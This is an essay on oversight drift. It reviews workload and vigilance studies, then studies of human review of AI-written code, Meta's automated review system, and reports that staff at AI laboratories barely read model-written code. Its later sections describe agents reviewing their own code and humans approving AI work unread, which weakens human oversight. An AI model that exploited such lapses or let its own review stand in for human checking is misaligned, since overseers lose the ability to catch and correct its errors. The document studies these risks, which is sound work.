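Hand-washing resembles a check in that people can skip it without visible harm. Chang, Schweizer and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of workload on hand hygiene compliance*, analysed 42,349 occasions on which intensive care staff should have cleaned their hands. Staff did so about 40% of the time, whether there were 5 such occasions an hour or nearly 30. Beyond 30, compliance fell by about 1% with each extra occasion. Staff apparently had enough slack to absorb the extra work up to that point. An older study put the start of the decline at only 10 occasions an hour, so the threshold probably varies a good deal between workplaces.

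The mix of staff also changed, with doctors accounting for more of the occasions in busy periods. Doctors complied less than nurses at every level of workload, but their compliance rose, while nurses' compliance did not change significantly. After Chang and colleagues adjusted for the type of worker, glove use and isolation precautions, the odds of compliance were only 7% lower in busy periods (more than 20 occasions an hour) than in quiet ones (12 or fewer). The overall rate alone might therefore have misled a manager into thinking that everyone was getting careless.

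### Tired staff

Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied 4,157 caregivers in 35 hospitals, with 13.7 million occasions for hand-washing. Compliance fell by an estimated 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift. It averaged about 43% in the first hour and 35% in the last, according to AHRQ PSNet's *The impact of time at work and time off from work* (2015).

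Compliance declined more steeply when the work was more intense, which either fatigue or lack of time could explain. But compliance was higher after a longer break between shifts, and a break doesn't give anyone more time per patient. Fatigue is therefore the best explanation for at least part of the decline.

If staff become less careful during a shift but recover after a good rest, that is a lapse rather than drift. The decline could become lasting if a hospital lengthened its shifts or shortened the breaks between them. Fatigue also explains only a fairly small part of the missed hand-washing, because staff skipped it 57% of the time even in the first hour of a shift, when they were fresh.

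### Alarms that rarely mean anything

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues put cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital. They recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours and captured 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, only 13% in intensive care and 1% on an ordinary ward required any action.

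They then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alarms when no clinician was in the room. If the same patient had set off fewer than 30 useless alarms in the previous two hours, the modelled response time was 2.8 minutes in intensive care and 7.7 minutes on the ward. After 80 or more, the times were 8.5 and 15.6 minutes.

These differences are large, but the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. A nurse who is busy with another patient will respond slowly whether or not she trusts the alarms. On the ward, the median response was a little faster after 80 or more useless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The difference on the ward came from the slowest quarter of responses, which took at least 18 minutes after few useless alarms and at least 58 minutes after many.

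The same group then recorded 551 hours of care, with 38 nurses, 100 patients and 11,745 alarms. This time they could adjust for several factors at once. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours had no effect on response time. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, and those with more than two responded in 10.6. Nurses responded to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4.

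In *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (2017), MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues describe the two-hour count as a proxy for "acute alarm fatigue". The larger study is fairly good evidence against that kind of fatigue. But nurses may have learned over months or years that alarms seldom matter, since only 50 of the 11,745 alarms, or one in 235, required action. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes and the others in 8.8. This fits the explanation, although new nurses may also be more anxious or have easier patients.

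The researchers theorize that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to be life-threatening. If so, responding slowly to the average alarm is partly good judgement, and the danger is that nurses will also respond slowly to the rare serious alarm that looks like the others.

Clinicians also dismiss many of the computer reminders they receive. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested whether this is because they have too many uninformative reminders to sort through or because they grow numb to the same reminder over time. The data covered 112 primary care clinicians and about 1.27 million reminders about things like vaccinations and cancer screening, over three and a half years.

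Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept each one. Their acceptance also fell by 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Acceptance apparently depended on how much of the information in front of them was worth reading, not on how busy they were overall.

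Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians became desensitised to reminders over time. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance probably fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier randomised study found that the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians may become desensitised to some alerts but not others.

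A doctor may also read a repeated reminder and dismiss it because she dealt with the matter last month. The researchers could not judge over a million alerts one by one, but their attempt to separate the explanations was useful. A 2026 review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, recombines them by treating alert fatigue as a "unified construct", and cites Ancker and colleagues for this. A hospital that took this view might give its doctors longer breaks when it should be deleting duplicate reminders.

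### Missing what is rarely there

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed a far larger share of targets when targets were rare. They also answered "absent" faster, as Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015) note in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*. Across many later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share people missed from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

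Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They separated how well people can tell a target from its surroundings (sensitivity) from how much evidence people want before they report one (the criterion). When targets were rare, sensitivity did not reliably change, but people wanted much more evidence, and the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations.

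For example, a hypothetical searcher catches 84% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of clean images. She then becomes stricter about what counts as a target, while her eyesight and attention stay the same. Under the standard model of such decisions, she might now catch 58% of targets and wrongly flag 4% of clean images.

If 20 of 1,000 images contain a target, she used to make about 159 mistakes and now makes about 44. She makes fewer mistakes because she raises fewer false alarms, but she now misses 8 targets instead of 3. If the targets are tumours, the 5 extra misses matter more than all the false alarms she avoided.

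The average shift is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results had usable data. The shift was larger when experimenters told people after each image whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that "absent" was correct. In some realistic tasks, the effect vanished without feedback. Many people who check real work get no feedback on most of the items they pass, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect for them. On the other hand, in most of the experiments 2% to 5% of images contained targets, and cancers in screening are much rarer.

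It is unclear whether more time would help. Wolfe's group found that neither forcing people to answer more slowly nor having two people search together reduced misses, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also caused more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which enforced delays reduced the shift.

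Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. As their title says, they blame most of the misses on mind wandering. If they are right, telling checkers to be more suspicious won't help much unless it also keeps them interested.

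Planting known targets is a more promising but narrow remedy. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed planted targets into the images and gave people feedback on them, and people then missed fewer rare targets. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the experimenters planted it. Eye tracking suggested that people had learned to look for the features of the planted targets, without searching more of the image. A ward that planted only wrong doses might therefore train its nurses to catch wrong doses but do little to help them catch wrong drugs.

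### When interruptions pile up

Extra work can also overwhelm an organisation suddenly. *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) starts from the 1977 runway collision of two Boeing 747s in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. One of the crews had been dealing with an unplanned diversion, a limit on their working hours, a drifting cloud and garbled radio messages. None of these was especially unusual, so Rudolph and Repenning asked whether the number of ordinary interruptions alone could cause a disaster.

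In their mathematical model, interruptions join a pile and stay there until people resolve them. Stress depends on the size of the pile:

Stress = (interruptions pending ÷ time in which people want to clear them) ÷ normal rate of resolving them

Suppose people in the model normally resolve 10 interruptions a minute and want to clear the pile within a minute. Their stress is 1 with 10 interruptions pending and 2 with 20. A little more stress makes them work faster, which shrinks the pile. Beyond a certain level of stress, they start to make mistakes, and any interruption they handle wrongly stays in the pile. The pile then grows, which adds to their stress and slows them down further. The model therefore has a tipping point beyond which performance collapses, even if new interruptions arrive no faster.

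In one simulation, interruptions arrived at twice the usual rate for one minute, and the organisation recovered. In another, the rate rose by 120% for one minute, and the organisation collapsed a few minutes after the rate had returned to normal. Greater variation could also cause a collapse, even when the average stayed at 10 arrivals a minute. Doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 was enough to make a stable run collapse. A manager who plans staffing around the average week may therefore have too few people when an hour is unusually busy.

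The tipping point follows from the assumption that performance first rises and then falls with stress. This assumption goes back to experiments that gave mice electric shocks, and psychologists still argue about how widely it holds. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or hours, and exclude interruptions that people can safely ignore for a while, such as emails. They did not fit the model to data from a real organisation, so it can't predict where a particular team would tip.

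A queue of items to check also differs from a cockpit in how soon people discover their mistakes. The model assumes they do so immediately, so a badly handled interruption remains in the pile. But when a checker approves a faulty item, it leaves the queue, and nobody may find the fault for months. She can always keep up by looking less carefully, and the backlog that would have alerted her manager never appears.

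### More errors caught, and many more missed

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the checker never gets tired or complacent. She has 2,000 minutes a week and divides them equally among the items. If she spends *t* minutes on a faulty item, she catches the error with probability 1 − exp(−*t*/10). She therefore catches 63% of errors in the first 10 minutes on each item, and 63% of the rest in the next 10.

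| | 100 items, 5% faulty | 300 items, 5% faulty | 300 items, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per item | 20 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Faulty items | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Chance of catching each error | 86% | 49% | 49% |
| Errors caught | 4.3 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| Errors that escape | 0.7 | 7.7 | 3.1 |

When the number of items triples, she catches 7.3 errors a week instead of 4.3, but escapes rise more than elevenfold. Nobody logs an escape until it causes trouble, so anyone who reads only her log of caught errors will think the check is working better than before. At 1,000 items a week, she would catch 9.1 errors and miss 40.9. She would never catch more than 10 a week, however many items arrived.

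Better work only partly offsets the increase in volume. If the fault rate falls from 5% to 2% while the volume triples, escapes still rise from 0.7 to 3.1 a week. Her catches fall to 2.9, and her manager, who knows that the work has improved, will probably take this as good news. To keep escapes at 0.7, the fault rate would have to fall to about 0.44%, less than one-eleventh of the original rate.

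The curve accounts only for the lack of time. Fatigue would lower her chance of catching an error late in the week, and if she came to expect fewer errors once the rate fell to 2%, she might miss more than the table shows. The curve also treats all errors as equally harmful and hard to find, and assumes that she could find any of them with enough time, though she may lack the knowledge to recognise some. She would also spend part of the week reporting the errors she found and arguing about false alarms.

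The result is most sensitive to what happens in the first few minutes. Suppose she needs 5 minutes to understand an item before she can find any errors in it, so the curve starts only then. With 100 items, 5% of them faulty, she catches 3.9 of the 5 errors. With 300, she has less than 2 useful minutes for each item and catches 2.3 of the 15. Her log would now show a fall in the number of errors caught, which somebody might investigate.

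She would also do better to check 100 of the 300 items carefully and skip the rest, catching 3.9 errors instead of 2.3. Under the original curve, she would do better to look quickly at all 300, catching 7.3 errors instead of 4.3. A manager choosing between a quick check of everything and a careful check of a sample therefore needs to know how long people take to start finding errors. Timing a few checkers on items with seeded errors would give a rough estimate.

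## Is human checking of AI output slipping as its volume grows?

At one software company, work has roughly tripled, as it did for the checker in that calculation. In June 2025, its chief technology officer publicly set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per person within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on anyone's use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90% of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

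He and colleagues used the records of 802 developers there to trace what this did to review:

| | Before | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of people reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that at least one human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment that a human wrote | 39% | 21% |
| Share with only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
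| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller share of changes and commented less often on the ones they did review. The share of reviewed changes with a human comment fell from 44% to 31%. If it had stayed at 44%, the share of all changes with a human comment would have fallen only to about 30%, instead of 21%.

The total number of pull requests tripled, and reviewers commented on roughly 1.7 times as many as before. But there were also more reviewers, and the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests with no human comment grew about fourfold, and the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so an approval without comment in 2026 typically covered more code. AI presumably saved developers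 some time on writing code, but if they spent it on review, there was little sign of that in their comments.

Waiting times suggest that the company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through careful review, rather than by speeding that review up. He and colleagues found that the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took around 66 hours or more at the peak, and less time afterwards. Among pull requests with a human comment, the figure peaked at around 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI reviewers approve some changes automatically.

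### The same people, a few months apart

A company's averages can fall because different people are reviewing different code. Yu and colleagues therefore followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, in fairly popular open-source projects, during seven months of 2025. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

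When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an early and a late half, the approval rate rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. This is consistent with the larger rise between the first and last tenth, because each half averages over part of the rise. The smaller rise is a better guide to the typical reviewer. The median person had done only 17 reviews, so the figures for the first and last tenth depend heavily on a few people who had done many more. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% did not change.

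The drop in requests for changes accounts for only about two-fifths of the rise in approvals. The rest came from a drop in reviews where people commented without approving or requesting changes, from about 61% of all reviews to 52%. Reviewers may have stopped asking questions, or they may have had fewer to ask.

In the same projects, the approval rate for AI-written pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient toward all code. This comparison is weaker than the one that tracks individual reviewers, because the mix of reviewers changed over time.

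The median time between the opening of an AI agent's pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. This includes time when the pull request sat unread, so the increase doesn't show that reviewers took greater care. Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had longer queues and spent less time reading. The fall in comments fits this explanation, but the study did not measure reading time.

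### Firms where review became stricter

Chen and Stratton (2026), two Harvard economists with far more data, found nearly the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* uses records from a company that helps firms monitor their engineering teams. It compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding agents, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened without adoption. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, adoption led to longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes that needed revision.

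The November version covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that after firms adopted agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. Woodruff, who writes a newsletter about software, had claimed earlier the same week that most teams rubber-stamp code when its volume surges. He withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

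Other figures in the same version make the change look less dramatic. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms put 43.4% more labour into review, while lines of code rose by 44%. If we can combine these estimates, reviewers spent about as much effort on each line as before, which would be a much better result than the one at He and colleagues' company. The much longer review times presumably include time spent waiting for the author to make fixes.

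Reviewers also seem warier of AI-written code than of other code. Even at that company, AI-written pull requests received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size. They took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge and were no less likely to get a human review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code.

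There is also indirect evidence that people are still holding code back. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) find that much of the gain from AI in writing code disappears before the software reaches users, which they attribute to human bottlenecks. If review had become a formality, one might expect more of the extra code to get through. But review is only one of the human steps, and deciding what to build could just as well cause the delay.

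### Can both results be right?

The studies make different comparisons. Reviewers can give AI-written code more attention than human-written code this month and still give both less attention than they did last year, which seems to be what happened at He and colleagues' company.

The size of the surge probably matters too. Chen and Stratton's firms had about 36% more pull requests to review after adopting agents, and He and colleagues' company had 210% more. A firm can handle a moderate increase by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, and Chen and Stratton estimate that firms did so. It can't easily triple its reviewers, because they need to know the code. In the 655 firms, 82.8% of reviews came from someone already familiar with the code, compared with an expected 17.2% had firms picked reviewers at random. Hand-washing in intensive care held steady until the workload passed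 a threshold, and code review may do the same. If so, comments per change should have fallen at the firms in Chen and Stratton's data whose output grew most, even though the average rose.

Another possibility is that people start out more careful than usual with an unfamiliar tool and then relax. Average scrutiny after adoption could then be higher than before, as Chen and Stratton found, while each reviewer's scrutiny declined with experience, as Yu and colleagues found. Plotting comments per change for each month after adoption would help settle this.

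The firms Chen and Stratton studied and the projects Yu and colleagues studied are not typical of everyone who reviews AI-written code. Woodruff points out that firms that pay to monitor their engineers may be unusually disciplined. Some of the additional comments may also have come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms had adopted, although humans still did most of the reviewing. Yu and colleagues' data come from open-source projects in the first half of 2025, when AI agents were much weaker than they are now.

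Even where review has not slipped, managers have a strong reason to loosen it. Chen and Stratton's model predicts that software output will rise by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding does. In Rasmussen's terms, this gap is a steep cost gradient. Woodruff worries that a firm could shorten its approval times either by making changes easier to understand or by approving more of them automatically, and that a manager who looked only at the approval times could not tell which.

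### What reviewers notice about their own work

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 24 developers at a large multinational software company and a survey of 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant questions, 35% said that at least half the time they had reviewed a change less thoroughly than they wanted to. This happened more often than before AI-assisted coding for 47% and less often for 19%. Many also felt more pressure to hurry. One interviewee said of the people who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

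Yet when Newman and colleagues asked respondents how AI tools had affected the quality of their reviews, 78% said it was better and only 4% said it was worse. Different people answered the two questions, and the answers may also describe different things. A reviewer who asks an AI to list the likely bugs, and then reads only those parts of the code, may catch more bugs than she used to while reading far less. Her reviews would then be better even though she does less of the checking herself.

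Reviewers may also have shifted their attention to other matters. Developers agreed, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews now focus more on high-level concerns, such as whether the design makes sense, and by 56% to 15% that they spend more effort making sure a change solves the right problem. This shift could look like a decline in depth if measured by the number of comments. A reviewer who used to point out eight badly named variables and now asks one good question about whether the feature should exist leaves 88% fewer comments, but may be doing a better job.

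However, some errors are visible only in the details. 40% of developers reported seeing subtly wrong code more often, and 26% reported seeing it less often. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem in a mail program but would have broken the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Another interviewee used to skim the work of colleagues who usually wrote good code, but now felt that every change needed as much scrutiny as an intern's.

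The survey depends on people's memories of how they worked before AI, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Developers who felt overwhelmed by review may have been more likely to respond. Still, many respondents don't think they review as carefully as they used to, which is useful evidence against one innocent explanation of the silent approvals, that reviewers read just as carefully as before but write less down.

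### Better code, or less attention?

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits their results better than justified trust, in which reviewers approve more of an AI agent's work because the work has improved. They acknowledge that they could not measure the quality of the code. But they argue that if reviewers had merely learned to trust the agents, approvals would have risen while reviewers kept inspecting the code as closely as before. Instead, comments fell, and fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most.

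This argument seems weak, because the number of comments depends on the number of problems as well as the reviewer's effort. A reviewer who reads every line with the same care all year and writes one comment for each problem she finds will write 22% fewer comments if the agent makes 22% fewer mistakes. She will also approve more changes. If some reviewers' agents improve more than others', the reviewers with the largest rise in approvals will also have the largest fall in comments.

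Yu and colleagues have some evidence against the explanation that approvals rose because the agents improved. The size of the pull requests hardly changed, so the agents were probably not just submitting easier work. When the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each reviewer, approvals rose with the number of reviews the person had done but hardly at all with the date, which should have mattered more if the agents were improving. But each person's review count also rises with the date, and with a median of 17 reviews per person, the two effects are hard to separate.

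The breakdown by agent doesn't settle the question either. Approvals rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot, but the changes for Devin, Codex and Cursor were small enough to be due to chance. Copilot in particular may have improved, or the other agents may just have had fewer reviewers.

Reviewers may also approve more AI-written code because they get better at using the agent, even if the agent doesn't improve and they review just as carefully. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that people who review AI-written pull requests are often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code. Many of these reviewers may have given the agent its task. Someone who does this 17 times will probably learn which tasks the agent handles well and how to describe them. Her approvals would then rise and her comments fall as she gained experience, whatever the date, and she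 would have no reason to change how she reviews human-written code. This explanation fits Yu and colleagues' main findings about as well as habituation does.

Growing trust in AI-written code is a less convincing explanation for the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company, since reviewers commented on that code slightly more than on the rest. A better explanation is that review bots, which wrote about half of all comments, had already pointed out the obvious problems. If the code's author had then fixed them, a human reviewer may have had nothing to add, and some silent approvals would be reasonable.

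Better code might not be enough to keep the company safe, though. By the earlier calculation, with 3.1 times as many pull requests, the share with a dangerous error has to fall by at least two-thirds just to keep the number of escapes level.

### Handing over the check on purpose

Some organisations have chosen to replace human review, and Meta has published one of the clearest examples. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that over the past year, the amount of code in each human-submitted change at Meta rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply roughly three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

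Meta's RADAR system estimates how risky each code change is, automatically reviews some of the low- and medium-risk changes, and sends riskier ones to people. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The merged changes caused production incidents (failures in the live service) about a fiftieth as often as other changes, and developers reverted them about a third as often.

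Those comparisons are weak evidence of whether automatic review is as good as human review, because RADAR handles the safer changes. A reviewer that caught nothing would also have a low incident rate if it received only spelling corrections. Meta could test this by also sending a random sample of RADAR's changes to human reviewers and comparing what RADAR and the humans caught.

Still, Meta's engineers decided which changes people no longer need to review and measured what happened, so this is a change of policy rather than drift. It could become drift if Meta slightly widened its definition of "medium risk" every few months, each time because the last extension had caused no trouble. Meta could then lose track of the total change, much as Alaska Airlines did with its greasing intervals.

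It is harder to say how deliberate the change was at He and colleagues' company. Somebody must have decided to install AI reviewers, and later to let them approve changes automatically. But the chief technology officer's announced goal was about the number of merged pull requests. The records of pull requests can't show whether any manager also decided that humans should comment on only a fifth of them, or even knew this had happened.

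Many organisations seem to have let AI take over part of the checking without deciding what people should still do. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of these, 47% worked at organisations that relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 14% had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in showing problems with review.

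An agent that reviews its own code may also be a poor second check, because it could repeat the misunderstanding that led to the error, like the two reviewers in the invented company who skip the same awkward file. A human who sees that the AI reviewer found nothing may then approve the change without reading it. In that case, all three apparent safeguards (a careful author, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer) depend on the same model.

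Formal rules don't necessarily keep human checking from slipping. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, which found AI policies in 118 of them. About 74% of those policies required human involvement, but a single click on "approve" could satisfy a requirement like that.

### What reverts and bug reports can miss

The best evidence that less human review has done no harm is that the usual signs of harm have not increased. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests. According to Woodruff, bug reports per developer did not change significantly at the firms Chen and Stratton studied.

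For a developer who used AI as much as the average in April 2026, He and colleagues estimate that reverts rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The developer's pull requests were no more likely to be reverted, but the total number of reverts still grew.

Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old problems or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. This finding is mildly reassuring, but the comparison would miss a bug that took a month to appear or that another developer fixed.

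Reviewers who understand less of the code may take longer to recognise a problem or trace it to the change that caused it, which delays the revert. A team can also fix a mistake with a new change instead of a revert, and AI has made new changes easy to make.

Rare, severe errors are the hardest to see in such totals. Suppose a company merges 10,000 pull requests a month, of which 200 are reverts, and five of those reverts undo errors that could have destroyed customers' data. If weaker review triples the number of these errors to 15 a month, total reverts rise to 210. But chance alone would commonly move the monthly total by about 14 in either direction, so a manager who watched only the revert rate would see no reason to worry.

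Chen and Stratton's count of bug reports has a similar weakness. Woodruff notes that it does not cover outages, and that one of the 21 engineers interviewed described outages caused by AI-written code. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve all AI-written code. One account can't show how common such outages are, but it is an example of an organisation moving back from the boundary of safe performance after outages.

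He and colleagues conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That caution is appropriate because their data end in April 2026, when much of the AI-written code was a few months old.

### Which changes meet the four conditions?

The table takes the four conditions for drift one by one:

| Study | Has practice changed? | Gradually? | Did nobody choose the total? | Has the margin shrunk? |
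|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Yes, in coverage and depth | Over months, although AI review spread quickly | Unclear: managers chose some of the steps | Unknown: reverts are too crude a measure |
| Yu and colleagues | Yes, in the same people | Yes, with ups and downs | Probably | Unknown: the code may have improved |
| Chen and Stratton | Yes, toward stricter review | The averages can't show this | Unclear: firms moved people into review | No sign of it in bug reports |
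| Newman and colleagues | Many reviewers think so | Unknown | Plausible, since many felt pressure to hurry | Unknown: AI tools also helped |
| Meta's figures, from Houck | Yes, for the changes RADAR handles | Unknown | No: engineers designed the change | Unknown: RADAR handles safer changes |

Yu and colleagues come closest to showing drift. The shift they found was probably not planned, since it occurred among 400 people in many separate projects. Their study lacks evidence about the margin, but somebody could still collect it because the code is public. Experienced programmers could examine a random sample of the changes that these reviewers approved, without knowing which were approved early and which late. If serious errors were more common in the late ones, habituation would be a much better explanation than improved code. If they were less common, the reviewers were probably right to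 relax.

The most useful missing evidence about the company He and colleagues studied is what its managers decided. The fall from 89% to 68% would look like Meta's policy if they had written down in 2025 which changes could skip human review, and had then checked those changes for errors. It would look much more like drift if they first learned the figure from the researchers.

### Approving actions and editing drafts

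The results for code review may not carry over to other work. For example, when people let an AI agent carry out a task on their computer, they can often choose between approving each action and letting it run. An experienced user who approves far fewer individual actions than she did as a beginner may have stopped paying attention, or she may be watching the agent's progress and interrupting when it goes wrong, which could be a better use of her time than approving every action. The number of approvals could be the same in both cases, so one would also need to know how often she interrupts and how many harmful actions she fails to stop.

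The same problem arises when doctors edit AI-drafted notes or messages. If a doctor changed 60% of the drafts in January and 30% in December, the drafts may have improved, or she may have stopped reading them closely. With patients' permission, a clinic could compare a sample of her final notes from both months with recordings of the appointments. More errors in the December notes would suggest that her checking had slipped, while fewer would suggest that the drafts had improved enough to outweigh any loss of care.

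Mistakes may also be harder to undo in medicine than in software. Programmers can revert a bad change, often within minutes, and automated tests may catch it before any customer sees it. If a doctor sends a patient a message with the wrong dose, the patient may take the drug before anyone rereads it. A decline in checking that causes only a few extra reverts at a software company could therefore bring a clinic much closer to the boundary of safe performance.

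## Are checks slipping inside the laboratories that build AI?

AI companies have less room for error than most software firms when they use AI to build their next model. Ronald Bodkin and two colleagues point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that flaws in the research can pass into the trained model, where they may escape detection. Removing a flaw then requires training the model again.

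### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures from OpenAI (80%) and Google (75% of new code). The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

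Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But reviewers still have to deal with the extra lines, whatever their quality. If engineers used to spend an eighth of their time reading each other's code, reading eight times as much with the same care would take all their time.

Anthropic expects people to switch entirely from writing code to reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as human code. It warns that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if reviewers can't keep up. In the same article, it reports that human review has already become "a new bottleneck" at the company. So reviewers there are still holding code back, but the company has a strong reason to loosen review.

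In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that laboratories could publish: how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the laboratory divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) gives the widely reported figure for the first measure. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, from the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), adds that the 26% was for August, up from below 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

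"Leads" here means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. The share can therefore rise from 1% to 26% even if people still approve every result. Bodkin and colleagues note that the definition does not require the person to understand what they approve, so the figure has the same weakness as the second signature on the invented ward.

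Claude also did much of the measuring. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff did them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate the change in people's work. If many tasks were just below the threshold in February, a small change could have moved them all above it.

OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it reported reaching its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday, according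 to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

These agents still need supervision. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that in November the agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

### What staff say about reading code

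None of these figures measures how carefully people read the code, but Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI employees on the subject. Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and added that researchers were losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models do. A researcher who posts under the name roon wrote that staff had no real choice but to ask one copy of the model GPT-6 Astra to read another's output. Roon thought people had still been reading the code "1-1.5 generations ago", meaning model generations.

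One Anthropic employee said in the spring of 2026 that they hadn't written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Anthropic published both remarks as individual views.

This evidence comes from four people, none of whom said what share of the code goes unread. Selsam was writing about the dangers of AI and may have picked the most worrying examples, while Anthropic chose its quotations for an article about how fast its work was changing. Someone who barely looks at raw code may still study the test results closely. Roon's remark is the most useful for detecting drift because it compares two dates, but it is one person's recollection.

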